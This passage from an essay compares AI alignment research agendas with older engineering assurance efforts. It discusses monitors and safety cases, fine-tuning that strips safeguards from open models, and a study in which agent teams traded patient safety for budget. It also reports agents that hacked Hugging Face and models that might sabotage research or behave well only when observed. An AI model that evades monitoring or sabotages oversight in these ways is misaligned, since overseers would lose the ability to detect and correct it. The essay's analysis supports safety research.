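DeepMind's safety cases could provide a different kind of evidence. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer might make:

- The model is not capable enough to cause severe harm.
- People or monitors would catch harmful actions in time.
- The training gave the model the intended goals.
- Researchers understand the model well enough to certify its behaviour.

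They warned in 2025 that the argument from lack of capability might soon stop applying, and said they were far from being able to argue from understanding. If the company published the details, an outsider in 2031 could check which argument it was relying on.

The Singapore documents contain one rough measure of progress. Anyone can retrain a model whose internal settings are public, and doing so can remove its safeguards. The 2025 edition reported that removing them often took only dozens of training steps, while the 2026 edition said the best methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstood several hundred steps of retraining. The two figures come from different studies and may not be comparable, but a standard version of this test would let outsiders follow progress from year to year.

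### Safety in teams of agents

The National Research Council's committee warned in 2002 that parts that work separately can fail when combined. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing single agents with teams of agents that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

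No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep to the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each of those 27 and $500 for each of the other 73, that would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

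The teams, each with a manager and eight coders, caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave just from how capable its model is or how that model behaves alone.

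Another Claude model searched the transcripts for the cause. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The gap shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own task and none takes responsibility for the whole. It explained much less of the gap in the news task.

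Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. The study covered only Claude models and gave them deliberately conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

The agendas only partly cover such failures. Shah and colleagues leave out "structural risks", which they define as harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls. Diffusion of responsibility only partly fits this definition, because it arises between agents but giving one agent a different job can do much to correct it. AISI plans to study agents that collude to evade monitoring and agents that destabilise markets, but its agenda does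 not mention agents that each leave safety to the others.

The 2026 Singapore agenda comes closest, with a section that calls for safe delegation between agents and protection against failures that spread. It doesn't mention agents learning to cheat from one another, but Vaid's experiments on that appeared only in November. Its omission of weaker safety in teams is harder to excuse, because Shen and others had reported that result earlier in the year, before Srinivasan and colleagues followed it up.

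### Whether alignment will lag like earlier assurance problems

The older cases matter for these agendas only if alignment resembles the problems in them. It does in at least two ways, because safe behaviour is hard to specify and the worst failures are rare. Developers also replace their models every few months. UK AISI describes the gap between what AI can do and the available safeguards as "growing fast".

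AI developers do have the advantage of being able to collect more evidence than carmakers. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out a serious failure rate of one per million tasks takes about three million tasks without such a failure. A company with a large fleet of agents could complete that many quickly, whereas Waymo needed years to drive enough miles.

But sabotage may be less obvious than a car crash. If monitors catch only a fraction *d* of serious failures, the number of apparently clean tasks needed rises to 3/(*pd*). At *d* = 0.1 that is 30 million, which may still be feasible. If a model misbehaves only when it can tell that nobody will notice, *d* is close to zero and no number of apparently clean tasks is enough. The comparison with earlier fields therefore holds for alignment, but for a different reason, because alignment researchers lack trustworthy observations rather than experience.

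### Whether AI will do the research

Past rates of progress may be a poor guide if AI does much of the work. The best evidence is from formal verification, where twenty years of slow progress was no basis for predicting how much Claude would prove in 2026.

Proof checkers could help AI answer many of UK AISI's theoretical questions quickly, but most other alignment research has no such checker. UK AISI points out that an AI doing research could be honest and still be wrong. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as its main aim.

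Researchers also need to know that the AI is not working against them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere. The 2026 Singapore document calls the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap.

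Faster safety research is also not enough if capabilities speed up more. Suppose a safety method is ten years away at the old pace, and the dangerous capability it guards against is twelve years away. If AI doubles the speed of safety research and triples the speed of capability research, the method takes five years and the capability takes four. The method would have arrived two years early but now arrives a year late. So even if past rates no longer apply, safety research could lag behind capabilities by as much as before, or more.

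### Whether there will be a second attempt

DARPA's racing teams could try again after the first race, but some researchers, including those at MIRI, think a failure to align superintelligence could leave nobody able to try again. Shah and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think developers can handle most risks by releasing a technology in stages and fixing the problems they observe, but that this approach won't work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They compare such harms to the fear during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility physicists had to rule out by calculation.

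So far, developers have been able to try again after failures. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and the 2026 Singapore writers judge that current systems are still not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. If abilities grow without sudden jumps, as Shah and colleagues assume, developers can rehearse on weaker models before they build dangerous ones. But these rehearsals may not be useful if models can recognise them.

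If there may be no second attempt, omitting a problem from a research agenda is more dangerous than underestimating how long it will take to solve. When a safety method is late, a developer knows it is missing and can wait for it, but a developer who hasn't noticed a problem won't wait for its solution. Fourteen of the sixteen older plans had a clear omission, so the current agendas probably have some too.

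Frequent revision is one easy defence, and the Singapore writers took only a year to give resilience and teams of agents more space. They acknowledge that contributors disagreed about priorities but do not describe the competing views. A minority report like Motorola's would show readers which dangers some contributors thought others had underrated.
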